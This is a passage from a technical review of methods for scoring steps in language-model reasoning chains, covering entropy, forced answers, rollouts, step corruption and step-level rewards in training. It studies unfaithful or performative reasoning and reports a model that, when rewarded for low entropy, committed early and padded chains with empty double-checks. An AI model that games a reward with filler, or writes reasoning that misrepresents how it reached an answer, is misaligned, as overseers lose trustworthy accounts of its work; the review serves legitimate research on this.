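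A bigger problem is that the average correlation depends on how often the model is right. When a chain moves toward the correct answer, entropy and the correct answer's surprisal usually fall together, so their correlation is close to +1. When a chain moves toward a wrong answer, entropy falls while the correct answer's surprisal rises, so the correlation is close to −1. With 80% of chains at +1 and 20% at −1, the average is 0.6. Training that only made the model right more often would raise this average. Comparing models with equal accuracy would help show whether training does anything more.

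The average correlation can be strongly positive while the average gain is negative. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 79.4%, and 80% of chains raise that probability to 99% while the rest lower it to 1%. The entropy falls in every chain, and the average correlation is 0.6. But the average gain is 0.8 × 0.22 − 0.2 × 4.37, or about −0.70 nats.

Entropy was still a useful predictor for some models. On GSM8K, in the models with positive correlations, entropy separated correct from incorrect chains well before the end, then leveled off near zero. In the other models, it leveled off at a higher value and sometimes rose again late in the chain. A developer could reasonably use entropy to predict which of a model's chains are correct after checking it on similar problems with known answers. Checking it on easier problems may not be enough, given the DeepSeek result.

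### Uncertainty about the next word

Some scores use the model's uncertainty about the next token of its reasoning, which differs from its uncertainty about the answer. After "Twelve pens at 3 dollars each come to", the next token is almost certainly 36, so the next-token entropy is close to zero even if the model cannot apply the discount. Once the chain has reached 28.80, the model may be equally likely to continue with "So" or "Therefore", which gives 1 bit of next-token entropy even though no uncertainty about the answer remains.

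*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) averages the next-token probabilities over all the tokens in a step to get one distribution over the vocabulary per step. It then measures the distance between these distributions, mainly with Kullback-Leibler divergence. One score compares each step with the next, and the other compares each step with the last. The paper treats the last step's distribution as that of the final answer, but that step usually contains many other words, so a small distance from it may just reflect similar wording.

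One study tested three 7-billion-parameter models on AIME and MATH problems and on medical exam questions. On the MATH problems, the distance from each step to the last one shrank steadily in both correct and incorrect chains, and the two curves were almost parallel. Getting closer to a conclusion was therefore no sign that it was right. The distance between neighboring steps was more informative, because it generally fluctuated more in incorrect chains.

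Freja and colleagues also trained classifiers on these distances to predict whether the final answer was correct. Simple classifiers reached an AUC of up to 0.82 on mathematics. The abstract reports 0.97 for neural networks given the distances in order, but this figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, where the model solved only 33 of 234 problems. The other results in the same row match what a classifier would score if it made one mistake on a test set of 24 problems, three of which were solved correctly. If the test set was that small, the 0.97 is very weak evidence.

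Chain length may also explain some of the signal. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 60% of its short chains and 31% of its long ones. A network that receives one set of distances per pair of steps can also learn from the number of sets, which grows with chain length. On medical questions, the curves for correct and incorrect chains were nearly the same, and the simple classifiers had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.67.

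*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has used both kinds of uncertainty, and its current version tracks the entropy of the next reasoning token. The fall in this entropy at a single step barely distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones (AUC 0.49 to 0.53), but the trajectory over a whole chain did separate correct chains from incorrect ones.

An earlier version of the score measured uncertainty about the answer. Wei and colleagues gave a separate model the chain so far, followed by the correct answer, and averaged the model's entropy over the answer's tokens. On about 2,500 problems with human labels for the solution steps, the fall in entropy distinguished correct steps from first errors with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.67, depending on the scoring model. Average entropy fell steadily over correct chains but leveled off around the first error in incorrect ones.

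This earlier measure requires the correct answer but ignores the probability the scorer gives to its tokens. If the correct price begins with 28, a scorer that puts nearly all its probability on 34 has almost no entropy at the first token, just like one that puts it on 28. The error raises the entropy only if the scorer's predictions for the rest of the price become uncertain after 28 is supplied. A system without the correct answer cannot calculate this measure, so it might not find the same difference between correct and incorrect chains.

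### Rewarding a model for becoming certain

In the earlier version, Wei and colleagues also used the entropy as a training reward. If H₀ is the entropy before any reasoning and H₁ to H_T are the values after each of T steps, half of the quality score is

1 − (H₁ + … + H_T) / (T · H₀)

which is high when the entropy falls early and stays low. The other half is the share of steps at which the entropy falls. They multiply the total by a factor that favors short responses, and chains with a wrong final answer earn nothing.

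The accuracy figures below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, and the token figures are changes from the original model.

| Reward | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Correct answers only | 63.9%, 21% fewer tokens | 51.9%, 6% more tokens |
| Correct answers and short length | 60.9%, 19% fewer tokens | 48.3%, 16% fewer tokens |
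| Correct answers, short length and entropy | 64.0%, 30% fewer tokens | 49.2%, 27% fewer tokens |

Adding the entropy terms to the length reward made both models' responses shorter. The improvement in accuracy is less certain. The DeepSeek model gained 3.1 points, but 2.5 of these came from a 10-point gain on AIME 2024, which is only three of its 30 problems. When trained with a reward for correct answers alone, the DeepSeek model was about as accurate and Qwen was more accurate.

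Wei and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model on each half of the quality score separately. When they rewarded only low entropy throughout the chain, the model learned to commit to an answer early and fill the remaining steps with repeated calculations, using phrases such as "let me double-check". The repetition kept entropy low but added nothing, and accuracy collapsed within 20 training steps. When they rewarded only the share of steps with falling entropy, the model learned to make many small reductions in entropy without settling on an answer, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to around 70%.

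## Does a score near zero mean that a step was useless?

The repeated calculations that Wei and colleagues' model learned to write added nothing to its reasoning. Ordinary chains also contain many steps that leave the answer unchanged, but such a step can still be essential to the solution. Some training methods nevertheless treat all of these steps as padding and penalize a model for writing them.

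### How often the answer stays the same

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports how often forced answers change in chains from four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. The first forced answer is the one given before any reasoning. The ranges below cover all five models.

| Task | Chains in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
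| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Problems with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

Qwen3-4B's answers changed on more than three quarters of the numeric problems. The abstract's lower figure, 32% of queries, is for all four tasks combined.

As in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, the answer can stay the same while its probability changes a lot. The table shows how many questions had the same outcome with or without reasoning, not how many steps were useless.

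In chains where the answer did change, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 555 tokens after the last change on multiple-choice questions and 847 on numeric problems. Nobody can know at the time that a change is the last one, so the paper treats these tokens as the most that early stopping could save. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on numeric problems lowered accuracy by about 4%.

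### How much of a correct chain could go

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* measures how many steps could be cut from the end of a correct chain without losing the correct answer. The researchers looked for the shortest prefix after which the model gives the correct answer when forced to respond. If this prefix has k of the chain's N steps, the redundancy is 1 − k/N. They measured it on 1,880 correct chains for GSM8K and MATH problems. The table shows the MATH results, first with the model answering from its own cut-off chain and then with GPT-4o mini answering from it instead.

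| Model | Average steps | Redundancy, own answers | Own answers, hardest problems | Redundancy, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 46 | 91% | 85% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 | 61% | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 62 | 91% | 83% | 31% |

On GSM8K, redundancy was 68% to 93% with the models' own answers and 34% to 60% with GPT-4o mini's. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median chain needed only its first step.

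These numbers probably overstate how much of the reasoning was unnecessary. The shortest prefix the researchers tried had one step, so they can't distinguish questions that needed only the first step from questions that needed no chain. They also stopped at the first correct answer, even if the next step would have changed the model's answer. This matters because the models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* switched answers about 7 to 14 times per chain on numeric problems.

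Qwen3-30B-Thinking could do without 91% of its own steps, but GPT-4o mini could do without only 31% of the same steps. The paper suggests that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 can work out much of the solution without writing it down. If so, the short prefix was enough because of the model's ability rather than the prefix's content.

The researchers measure only whether the model still needs a step to answer, and they distinguish this from whether writing the step served no purpose.

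### How a definition can produce the result

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined individual steps in chains from nine models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens rather than forcing answers. The logit lens converts a model's internal state at a given layer into a probability for each possible next token. At the end of every step, they read the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed to that answer if that probability was above 0.3.

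They then compared this reading with the text. A step is a mismatch if the model is committed but hasn't yet written the answer, or has written it but isn't committed. A mismatched step counts as "confabulated" if it changes the probability by less than 0.02. This label applied to 58% of the 168,302 mismatches that their detectors recorded.

Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 chains and found that 90.1% of them changed the probability by less than 0.001, and that the committed answer never changed. They argue that if the steps were real checks, at least a few should have led the model to revise its answer.

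The definition guarantees most of this result. A check that made the model revise its answer would almost certainly move the probability by more than 0.02, so that step wouldn't be in the sample. The probability is also that of the correct answer, and it averaged 0.85 in these steps, so there was usually no mistake to find. The finding that nine in ten steps moved it by less than 0.001 is more informative, because the definition allowed changes of up to 0.02.

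A separate test supports their conclusion better. When they replaced the text of steps that had only the confabulated label, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a chain at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because many of the random cuts probably came before the correct answer had become likely.

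A flat reading can be badly misleading, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of an expression in four variables. In one step, Qwen2.5-14B applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and gets 16, but the reading stays at 0.00. The next step is "Therefore, the minimum value is 16," and the reading jumps to 1.00. The sentence that restates the result therefore gets all the credit for the derivation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens may detect that the model is about to write the answer rather than that it knows the solution. A forced-answer prompt would probably have elicited the 16 one step earlier.

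High readings are also hard to interpret. On ProsQA, a set of planning problems about paths through a graph, one model's reading passed 0.8 after the first step of a chain that continued for more than 30 steps. Yet the models that Li and colleagues tested solved over 94% of these problems with reasoning and almost none without it. Either the first step provides nearly all the benefit of reasoning, or a high reading doesn't mean that the model could have answered at that point.

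### Two bits that matter only together

Even a perfect scorer can give a necessary step a score of zero. Suppose a model has to look up two bits, A and B, and report their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and before any lookup the correct answer has a probability of 1/2.

The first step states A. The answer still depends entirely on B, so its probability stays at 1/2 and the gain is 0 bits. The second step states B, which raises the probability to 1, so the gain is 1 bit. If the model states B first, B gets 0 bits and A gets 1, so each step's score depends on the order of the steps.

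In the notation of mutual information, with Y as the answer, there are two ways to divide the same total:

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A) = 0 + 1

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B) = 0 + 1

The scores sum to 1 bit either way, but how that total is divided between the steps depends on the order in which the model wrote them.

Longer chains make the problem worse. If the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among ten bits is odd or even, the first nine lookups score zero and the tenth scores 1 bit, although leaving out any one of them would reduce the answer to a coin toss. A high share of zero scores therefore doesn't prove that most of a chain is padding.

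A step in a real chain can score near zero and still be useful. A plan such as "first find the full price, then apply the discount" may not help a model that has to answer immediately, even though it determines what the model calculates next. Defining a variable or listing the cases to consider can also score zero. These steps would get more credit from a score based on rollouts, because in a rollout the model can use them before it answers.

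Checks have a different problem, because they are useful mostly when they find a mistake. If an answer has a probability of 95% and a flawless check confirms it, the gain is only 0.07 bits. The same check would be far more useful in the 5% of cases where it exposed a mistake. Someone who scores only chains that were right all along will conclude that checking is useless.

### Sharing credit between steps

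The simplest remedy is to score steps in groups, as *ReCEval* did with runs of two or three. The two lookups together gain 1 bit in either order. Grouping works if the steps that belong together are adjacent, but a fact from step 3 may become useful only in step 40. Scoring every pair in a 50-step chain would take 1,225 scores, and some results depend on more than two steps.

Deleting one step at a time gives each lookup a score of 1 bit, because the two possible answers are equally likely without it. But deletion fails when a chain states a necessary fact twice. Removing either statement alone doesn't change the answer's probability, so both score zero even though one of them is necessary.

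Averaging the gain over every possible order of the steps would give each lookup half a bit. The Shapley value in game theory uses the same idea to divide a group's earnings among its members. The method is fair but rarely practical for reasoning, since ten steps have more than 3.6 million orders and most of them would make no sense.

### Measuring what later steps depend on

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* that scores based on a step's immediate effect miss contributions that only later steps bring out. Their method, RECAP, therefore combines two measures. The first, step efficacy, is the step's information gain averaged over the answer's tokens. The second, structural responsibility, is meant to capture how much the rest of the chain relies on the step.

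The responsibility calculation uses another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the chain without seeing the correct answer and marks which earlier steps each step uses. Each of these links has one of three types.

- *Support* means that the later step requires the earlier one.
- *Context* means that the earlier step helps but isn't logically necessary.
- *Restate* means that the later step only repeats the earlier one.

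The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1. Every step then passes its responsibility back to the steps it uses, in proportion to the weights of the links:

resp(i) = Σ [γ(i→j) / W(j)] · resp(j)

The sum covers every later step j that uses step i. γ(i→j) is the weight of the link, and W(j) is the total weight of all links into j. Support links have the highest weight, context links have a lower weight (0.5 in some of the experiments), and restate links have zero weight. Dividing by W(j) prevents a step from creating extra responsibility by citing many earlier steps.

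In the exclusive-or example, the final answer requires both bits, so each gets a responsibility of 1/2, whichever comes first. The order doesn't matter because responsibility depends on the links rather than on when the answer became probable.

But the results depend on the annotator's judgment. The correction in the pen problem uses the price of 36 dollars, which steps 1 and 2 both state. If the annotator links the correction to step 1, the calculation gets the credit. If it chooses step 2 instead, the restatement gets the credit and none passes back to step 1, because restate links have no weight.

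Responsibility also says nothing about correctness. If the pen chain had stopped after step 3 with the wrong answer of 34.80 dollars, the misleading remark about the discount would have had high responsibility, because the answer relied on it. Zhou and colleagues include step efficacy to deal with such cases. Their combined score is

M(i) = resp(i) · exp(α · s · gain(i))

where s is +1 if the chain earned more than the average for that question and −1 if it earned less, and α sets how much the gain matters. They cap very large positive and negative gains. A step with zero gain keeps all its responsibility, since exp(0) is 1. A step with zero responsibility scores zero, however large its gain.

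RECAP uses the score to adjust Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several chains for each question and compares each chain's reward with the group's average. All the tokens in a chain get the same signal, so the model learns to repeat the useless steps of a successful chain along with the useful ones. RECAP multiplies this signal by (1 − β) + β·w(i), where w(i) is the step's score divided by the chain's average score. With β = 0.3, a step that nothing depends on still gets 70% of the usual signal, so the adjustment is fairly gentle.

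### What the information gain contributed

On four mathematics benchmarks, RECAP made Qwen2.5-Math-7B 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate than plain GRPO did, and the model used 8% to 31% fewer tokens. RECAP also made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 2.0 to 5.4 points more accurate than GRPO did, but the model's chains were slightly longer on all four benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with parts of the method removed or scrambled. Their averages weight each benchmark by its number of problems, so GSM8K gets about 70% of the weight. The GRPO row below is an average of the paper's separate results with the same weighting.

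| Training signal | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and information gain | 81.9% | 352 |
| Responsibility only | 81.3% | 370 |
| Information gain only | 78.3% | 459 |
| Information gain, with responsibility values shuffled between steps | 79.1% | 340 |
| Information gain, with random responsibility values | 78.5% | 343 |
| GRPO without step scores | 79.0% | 466 |

Information gain alone did no better than using no step scores. Adding it to responsibility improved accuracy by 0.6 points and cut tokens by 5%, a small benefit that may be partly due to chance. For this training method, knowing which steps the later text relied on was much more useful than knowing which steps made the answer more probable.

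Accuracy fell by about 3 points when the responsibility values no longer matched their steps, which is evidence that responsibility identifies the redundant steps. Shorter chains are not evidence of this, because the shuffled and random versions produced chains as short as the full method's.

Zhou and colleagues also counted dead ends, which are steps with no path of links to the final answer. These made up 5% to 6% of steps after RECAP and 20% to 25% after GRPO. Claude Haiku 4.5 had both annotated the chains and supplied the training signal, but two other language models annotated the same chains and gave similar results. The number of equations fell by about a quarter during training while the number of tokens per equation hardly changed, so the model was doing fewer calculations rather than writing the same ones more briefly.

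A graph of links describes the written argument, but a model can write an orderly argument for an answer it had already reached. In one chain from Li and colleagues' study, the model calculates the average speeds of five runners to find the fastest, although the correct answer had a reading of 0.97 after the first step. The calculations would have high responsibility, because the written solution needs them, but almost no gain. This model may not have needed them to choose the runner.

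### Penalizing low-gain steps in training

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* attributes redundant reasoning to rewards that depend only on the final answer. The paper's theorem, that no model with a finite average chain length can be optimal under such a reward, is false as stated. The paper assumes that a problem requires K successful moves and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. A model that stops once it has made K successful moves always solves the problem, and it needs only K/p attempts on average. However, a reward for the final answer alone does not discourage extra steps.

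*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes extra steps costly, and makes low-gain steps cost the most. Its method, SWAP, samples a group of chains for each question and uses the median length of the correct ones as a target. A chain of length L that exceeds the target gets a total penalty of

P = λ · (L − target) / target

which SWAP divides among the steps with weights proportional to exp(−gain/τ). The temperature τ controls how unevenly it does so. Suppose that a two-step chain is 50% over the target, λ and τ are both 1, and the steps gain 1 and 0. The total penalty is 0.5, of which the first step gets 0.13 and the second 0.37.

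Each step also earns a reward if it raises the answer's log-probability above its previous high. In the exclusive-or example, the first lookup would earn no reward and receive most of any penalty. SWAP reduces this problem by crediting each token with the step rewards from that point to the end of the chain, relative to the average step. The first lookup therefore shares in the reward for the second, but so does any useless remark that comes before the second lookup.

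The researchers tested SWAP on five sets of competition problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8% and average length fell from 8,283 to 4,072 tokens. The table compares versions of the method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
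| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step rewards, length penalty divided equally | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Step rewards, length penalty mostly on low-gain steps (SWAP) | 53.4% | 3,486 |

SWAP cut length by 64% and improved accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, but most of this didn't come from targeting low-gain steps. Training without any length penalty cut length by 41% and brought most of the improvement in accuracy. One likely reason is that responses in training were limited to 12,000 tokens, and the untrained model averaged more than that on AIME problems. A chain that reached the limit before giving its answer could not earn a reward for it.

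Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the targeting. Moving the penalty toward low-gain steps cut another 25% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy, so the low-gain steps contained more text that the model could learn to do without. But each step was a block of about 350 tokens, and the result is an average over many blocks, so it doesn't show that any particular low-gain block was useless.

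Some steps that scored near zero were evidently useful. When the researchers gave the step rewards and penalties more weight, chains kept getting shorter, but accuracy eventually fell, most sharply on the difficult AIME problems. They conclude that strong penalties start to remove essential steps. The exclusive-or example gives a reason to expect this, since difficult problems are more likely to need several results before any of them helps with the answer.

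### Cutting a finished chain and learning to write a shorter one

SWAP's results don't show that the original model could have left out the same steps, because training changes the model as well as the length of its chains. On the pen problem, a trained model might write "12 × 3 × 0.8 = 28.80" and skip the separate calculation of the full price. That would show that the trained model can do both operations in one step, but the original model may still have needed two.

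Cutting a finished chain keeps the model fixed, so it better tests whether that model still needed the steps. But *How Much Thinking is Enough?* cuts only from the end. If a chain needs its first 30 steps out of 40, its redundancy is 25%, even if ten of those 30 are filler. To test whether low-gain steps were useless to the original model, one would also have to remove them from the middle of its chains and compare the result with removing the same amount of other text.

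The researchers also use hindsight to find the shortest sufficient prefix, because they compare each forced answer with the correct one. A model solving a new problem can't do this. Even if its answer was already right after step 5, it may have had no way to check that at the time. A redundancy of 91% therefore doesn't mean that training could make the chains 91% shorter at the same accuracy.

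## Does the score agree with what happens when the model continues or the step is changed?

Forced answers show how well a model does if it has to stop reasoning after a given step. Researchers can also let the model continue from there and count how often it reaches the correct answer, or change the step and measure how much worse the model does. These methods can give the same step very different scores.

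The first step of the pen problem is "Twelve pens at 3 dollars each come to 36 dollars." The table gives invented probabilities of the correct answer, 28.80 dollars.

| Method | Comparison | Probability with the step | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 1/16 without the step | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Rollouts | 60% without the step | 60% | 0 bits |
| Corruption, then a forced answer | 1/32 with "36" changed to "39" | 1/4 | 3 bits |

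The rollout score is zero because this model always multiplies 12 by 3 correctly when it continues. Its failures all come from the discount, so having the price written down doesn't change its chance of answering correctly. Corrupting the step lowers that chance more than leaving it out, because a missing price only leaves the answer uncertain, while a wrong price makes 31.20 dollars more likely.

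A planning step can show the opposite pattern. "Check whether the discount covers the whole order" might leave the forced answer's probability at 1/16 but raise the share of successful rollouts from 60% to 90%.

### Stopping and continuing

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines the commitment as the probability that a forced answer is correct, and the verdict as the probability that the final answer will be correct. Two chains can both have a verdict of 50% while one has a commitment of 75% and the other 25%. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 75% in the first chain and lower it to 25% in the second.

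The commitment and the verdict become equal when the chain ends, so at any earlier point

verdict − commitment = average change in the commitment still to come

An accurate verdict on whether the final answer will be correct does not predictably rise or fall as the model continues reasoning. If further reasoning were likely to ruin the answer, the verdict would already be lower. A model trained to predict final correctness therefore can't show by itself whether it is better to stop.

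The researchers forced an answer every 512 tokens in chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH problems. In 379 chains, a forced answer was correct within the first 2,048 tokens, and they sampled four continuations from the first point where this happened. The model usually kept the correct answer when it continued. It lost the answer 3.6% of the time, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept it.

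The agreement disappeared when the researchers inserted a sentence at 90 of these points. The sentence claimed to correct an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. Forced answers were then correct only 32.2% of the time, and 64.4% of them repeated the inserted answer. But when the model continued reasoning, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Information gain from forced answers would make the inserted sentence look very harmful, although the model nearly always recovered from it.

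Averages over many chains can also disagree with what happens within individual chains. When Zhou, Rong and Lin compared each of the same model's chains only with itself, forced-answer accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Average accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points over the same range, because chains with correct answers finished early and left the average. A graph of average gain by step number can have the same problem, since only long chains have a fiftieth step.

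In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared forced answers with rollouts sentence by sentence. They used 20 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems. For the forced-answer score, they sampled 100 immediate answers before and after each sentence and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets. For the rollout score, they sampled 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. From the second group, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original.

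Calculations had the highest forced-answer scores, while plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had the highest rollout scores. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a model may need a certain late sentence before it can answer correctly. Any answer forced before that sentence is then wrong, so forced answers can't show which earlier sentence led the model to it. Ten problems is a small sample, but the explanation is convincing and would apply to any score based on forced answers.

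### How the chance of success changes along a chain

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a prefix as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues:

potential = P(final answer is correct | question, reasoning so far)

This is the same quantity as the verdict. The estimate uses 128 rollouts per prefix, which keeps the standard error below 4.5 percentage points.

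They prove that the potential never falls on average over chains that end correctly. To see why, let x be the potential now and X the potential after the next token. Over everything the model might write, X averages to x. But a token that leads to a higher potential is more common among correct chains, in proportion to X, so

average of X over correct chains = E[X²] / x ≥ x

because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. Suppose that the potential is 0.5 and the next token will take it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. Nine tenths of the correct chains go through 0.9, so their average potential rises to 0.82. By the same calculation, the average over the incorrect chains falls to 0.18.

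Bachmann and colleagues connect this result to the idea that a chain of thought accumulates evidence. However, the theorem would also hold for a model that writes irrelevant text and then guesses. The rise comes from selecting the chains that succeeded, so it isn't evidence that the reasoning helped.

Individual chains are much less regular than the average. The table covers correct chains for AIME 2024 problems that each model solved only some of the time. "Insights" are sharp rises in potential, "tangents" are sharp falls, and "late spikes" are rises near the end of a chain whose potential had stayed close to zero.

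| Model | No notable falls | Insights | Late spikes | Tangents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 5% | 40% |

The paper concludes that reasoning models have more erratic potentials and more tangents. This is true within the Qwen family, but the Llama models, which are not reasoning models, were about as erratic as Qwen3-0.6B and more erratic than Qwen3-32B.

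Some changes in potential are easy to interpret. In one chain from Qwen2.5-7B, the potential fell when the model tried an inequality that couldn't give the exact minimum, then rose when the model noticed a symmetry and again when it solved a cubic equation. Other changes are surprising. In a problem about walking speeds, the potential rose little when the model set up and solved the equations for the speed. It rose much more when the model substituted the speed into an equation it already had, a step that a person would find easier. Bachmann and colleagues call such rises "jumps" and attribute them to weaknesses of the particular model.

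Most of the late spikes were guesses. For example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long chain with almost no potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating that its reasoning didn't support it. Flat stretches are harder to interpret because they may contain either no progress or a necessary step that the model can always do, such as a long multiplication.

### Finding the steps that change the outcome

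Rollout estimates are noisy, and a long chain has many steps that could seem important by chance. With 50 rollouts at each point, the difference between neighboring estimates has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reduce this noise by assuming that the probability stays flat for a while and then jumps. An algorithm looks for the jumps and is penalized for each one it adds. All the rollouts in a flat stretch are then pooled into one estimate. For a stretch of twenty steps, that estimate uses 1,000 rollouts and has a standard error below 2 points.

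They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the outcome's probability by more than 10 percentage points. The outcome is usually the chain's own final answer, right or wrong. In chains from Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential. This figure depends on the 10-point threshold. Twenty steps that each add 5 points could raise a model's chance of success from 0% to 100% without any of them counting as consequential.

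Steps that matter don't always look important. In one geometry solution, the model twice suspected a mistake. It first checked the problem setup, which changed nothing. It later checked the coordinates of a point and found a sign error, which raised the probability of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could find such steps by reading the chain. They asked four models to rate every step from −1 to 1, and also trained versions of the same models on rollout results to act as critics. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if consequential steps rank near the top. Guessing scores about 0.02. Because the rollout labels are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6.

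The best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of this ceiling on the main test set. Trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect chains but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. They may do better on incorrect chains partly because the consequential step is often the sentence that states the wrong answer, which is an easy clue. These results are a good reason not to judge a step's importance from its wording, since importance here depends on what the model would otherwise have written.

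The paper also reports that 61% of chains with thinking mode had a high chance of success from the first step, compared with 24% without it. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly by ensuring that problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the rollouts from the first step include all the reasoning that follows, so a high value there shows that the model will reliably solve the problem, not that it already has. In the pen example, a model could succeed in every rollout and still have only a 1/16 chance of being right when forced to answer immediately.

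### Corrupting a step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, change a step directly. Their score, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), compares the model's answer after the original chain with its answer after a chain containing an error. In a GSM8K solution, for example, "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" becomes "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". In a logic puzzle, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus". They delete everything after the altered step and read the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

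margin = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (original margin − corrupted margin) / |original margin|

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. If it falls to −2, a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one and NLDD is 125. A negative NLDD means corruption increased the margin in favor of the correct answer.

The paper includes S, the average spread of a model's logits, to make scores comparable between models. But S has no effect on NLDD, because both margins contain the same S and it cancels. Any comparability comes from dividing by the original margin.

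The researchers tested three models on GSM8K, bracket matching and logic puzzles. They define the reasoning horizon as the step, excluding the first, where corruption has the largest average effect. According to the abstract, this horizon falls 70–85% of the way through the chain, and later steps have little or even negative effect. The positions below come from the paper's list of horizons and chain lengths.

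| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 steps | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| Bracket matching, 12 steps | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Logic puzzles, 16 steps | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the last 15–30% of a chain is unnecessary. Only three of the nine positions fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to compare with it. The horizon is also defined as the maximum, which partly guarantees a weaker effect after it.

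Deleting the later steps makes the scores harder to interpret. Corrupting step 2 also removes steps 3 onward, so a large effect may come from the missing text rather than the error. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect is ambiguous too, because the steps before the error may already have been enough. When a late calculation is corrupted, the wrong number comes directly before the answer, where the model can easily copy it. This may be why the effect often peaks late.

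Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the logic puzzles correctly but had an average NLDD of −52.5. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model wrote its reasoning after settling on its answer. The chain's shorter length could also explain the score, because the comparison changes both content and length. Cutting the original chain at the same point, without adding an error, would test the effect of length alone.

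### Is altered text a fair test?

Changing a step can produce text that the model would rarely write, such as 15 times 2 equals 32. We may then learn little from its response about how it normally uses its reasoning. A large effect could be a reaction to the strange text, and a small one could mean that the model detected the error and did not use it. The 93.6% recovery after an inserted wrong answer shows that a model can easily overcome an artificial change, even when it still relies on its ordinary calculations.

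Ye and colleagues try to exclude strange text by limiting how far an altered chain can differ from the original. Its length may differ by at most two tokens, and its perplexity under the tested model may be at most 1.5 times the original's on GSM8K and 3.5 times on the other tasks. The looser limit still allows the text to be about 1.8 bits more surprising per token, which is a large difference over a whole chain. These filters probably remove nonsense, but they can't ensure that the model would have made the same mistake on its own.

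Cutting a chain short is also unnatural, though the prompt that forces an answer may matter less. In some of the truncated chains that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested, the model also answered without that prompt. In 85.7% of these cases, the two answers were both correct or both wrong. That rate is fairly reassuring for averages, but in about one case in seven only one of the answers was correct, which is a lot when scoring a single step.

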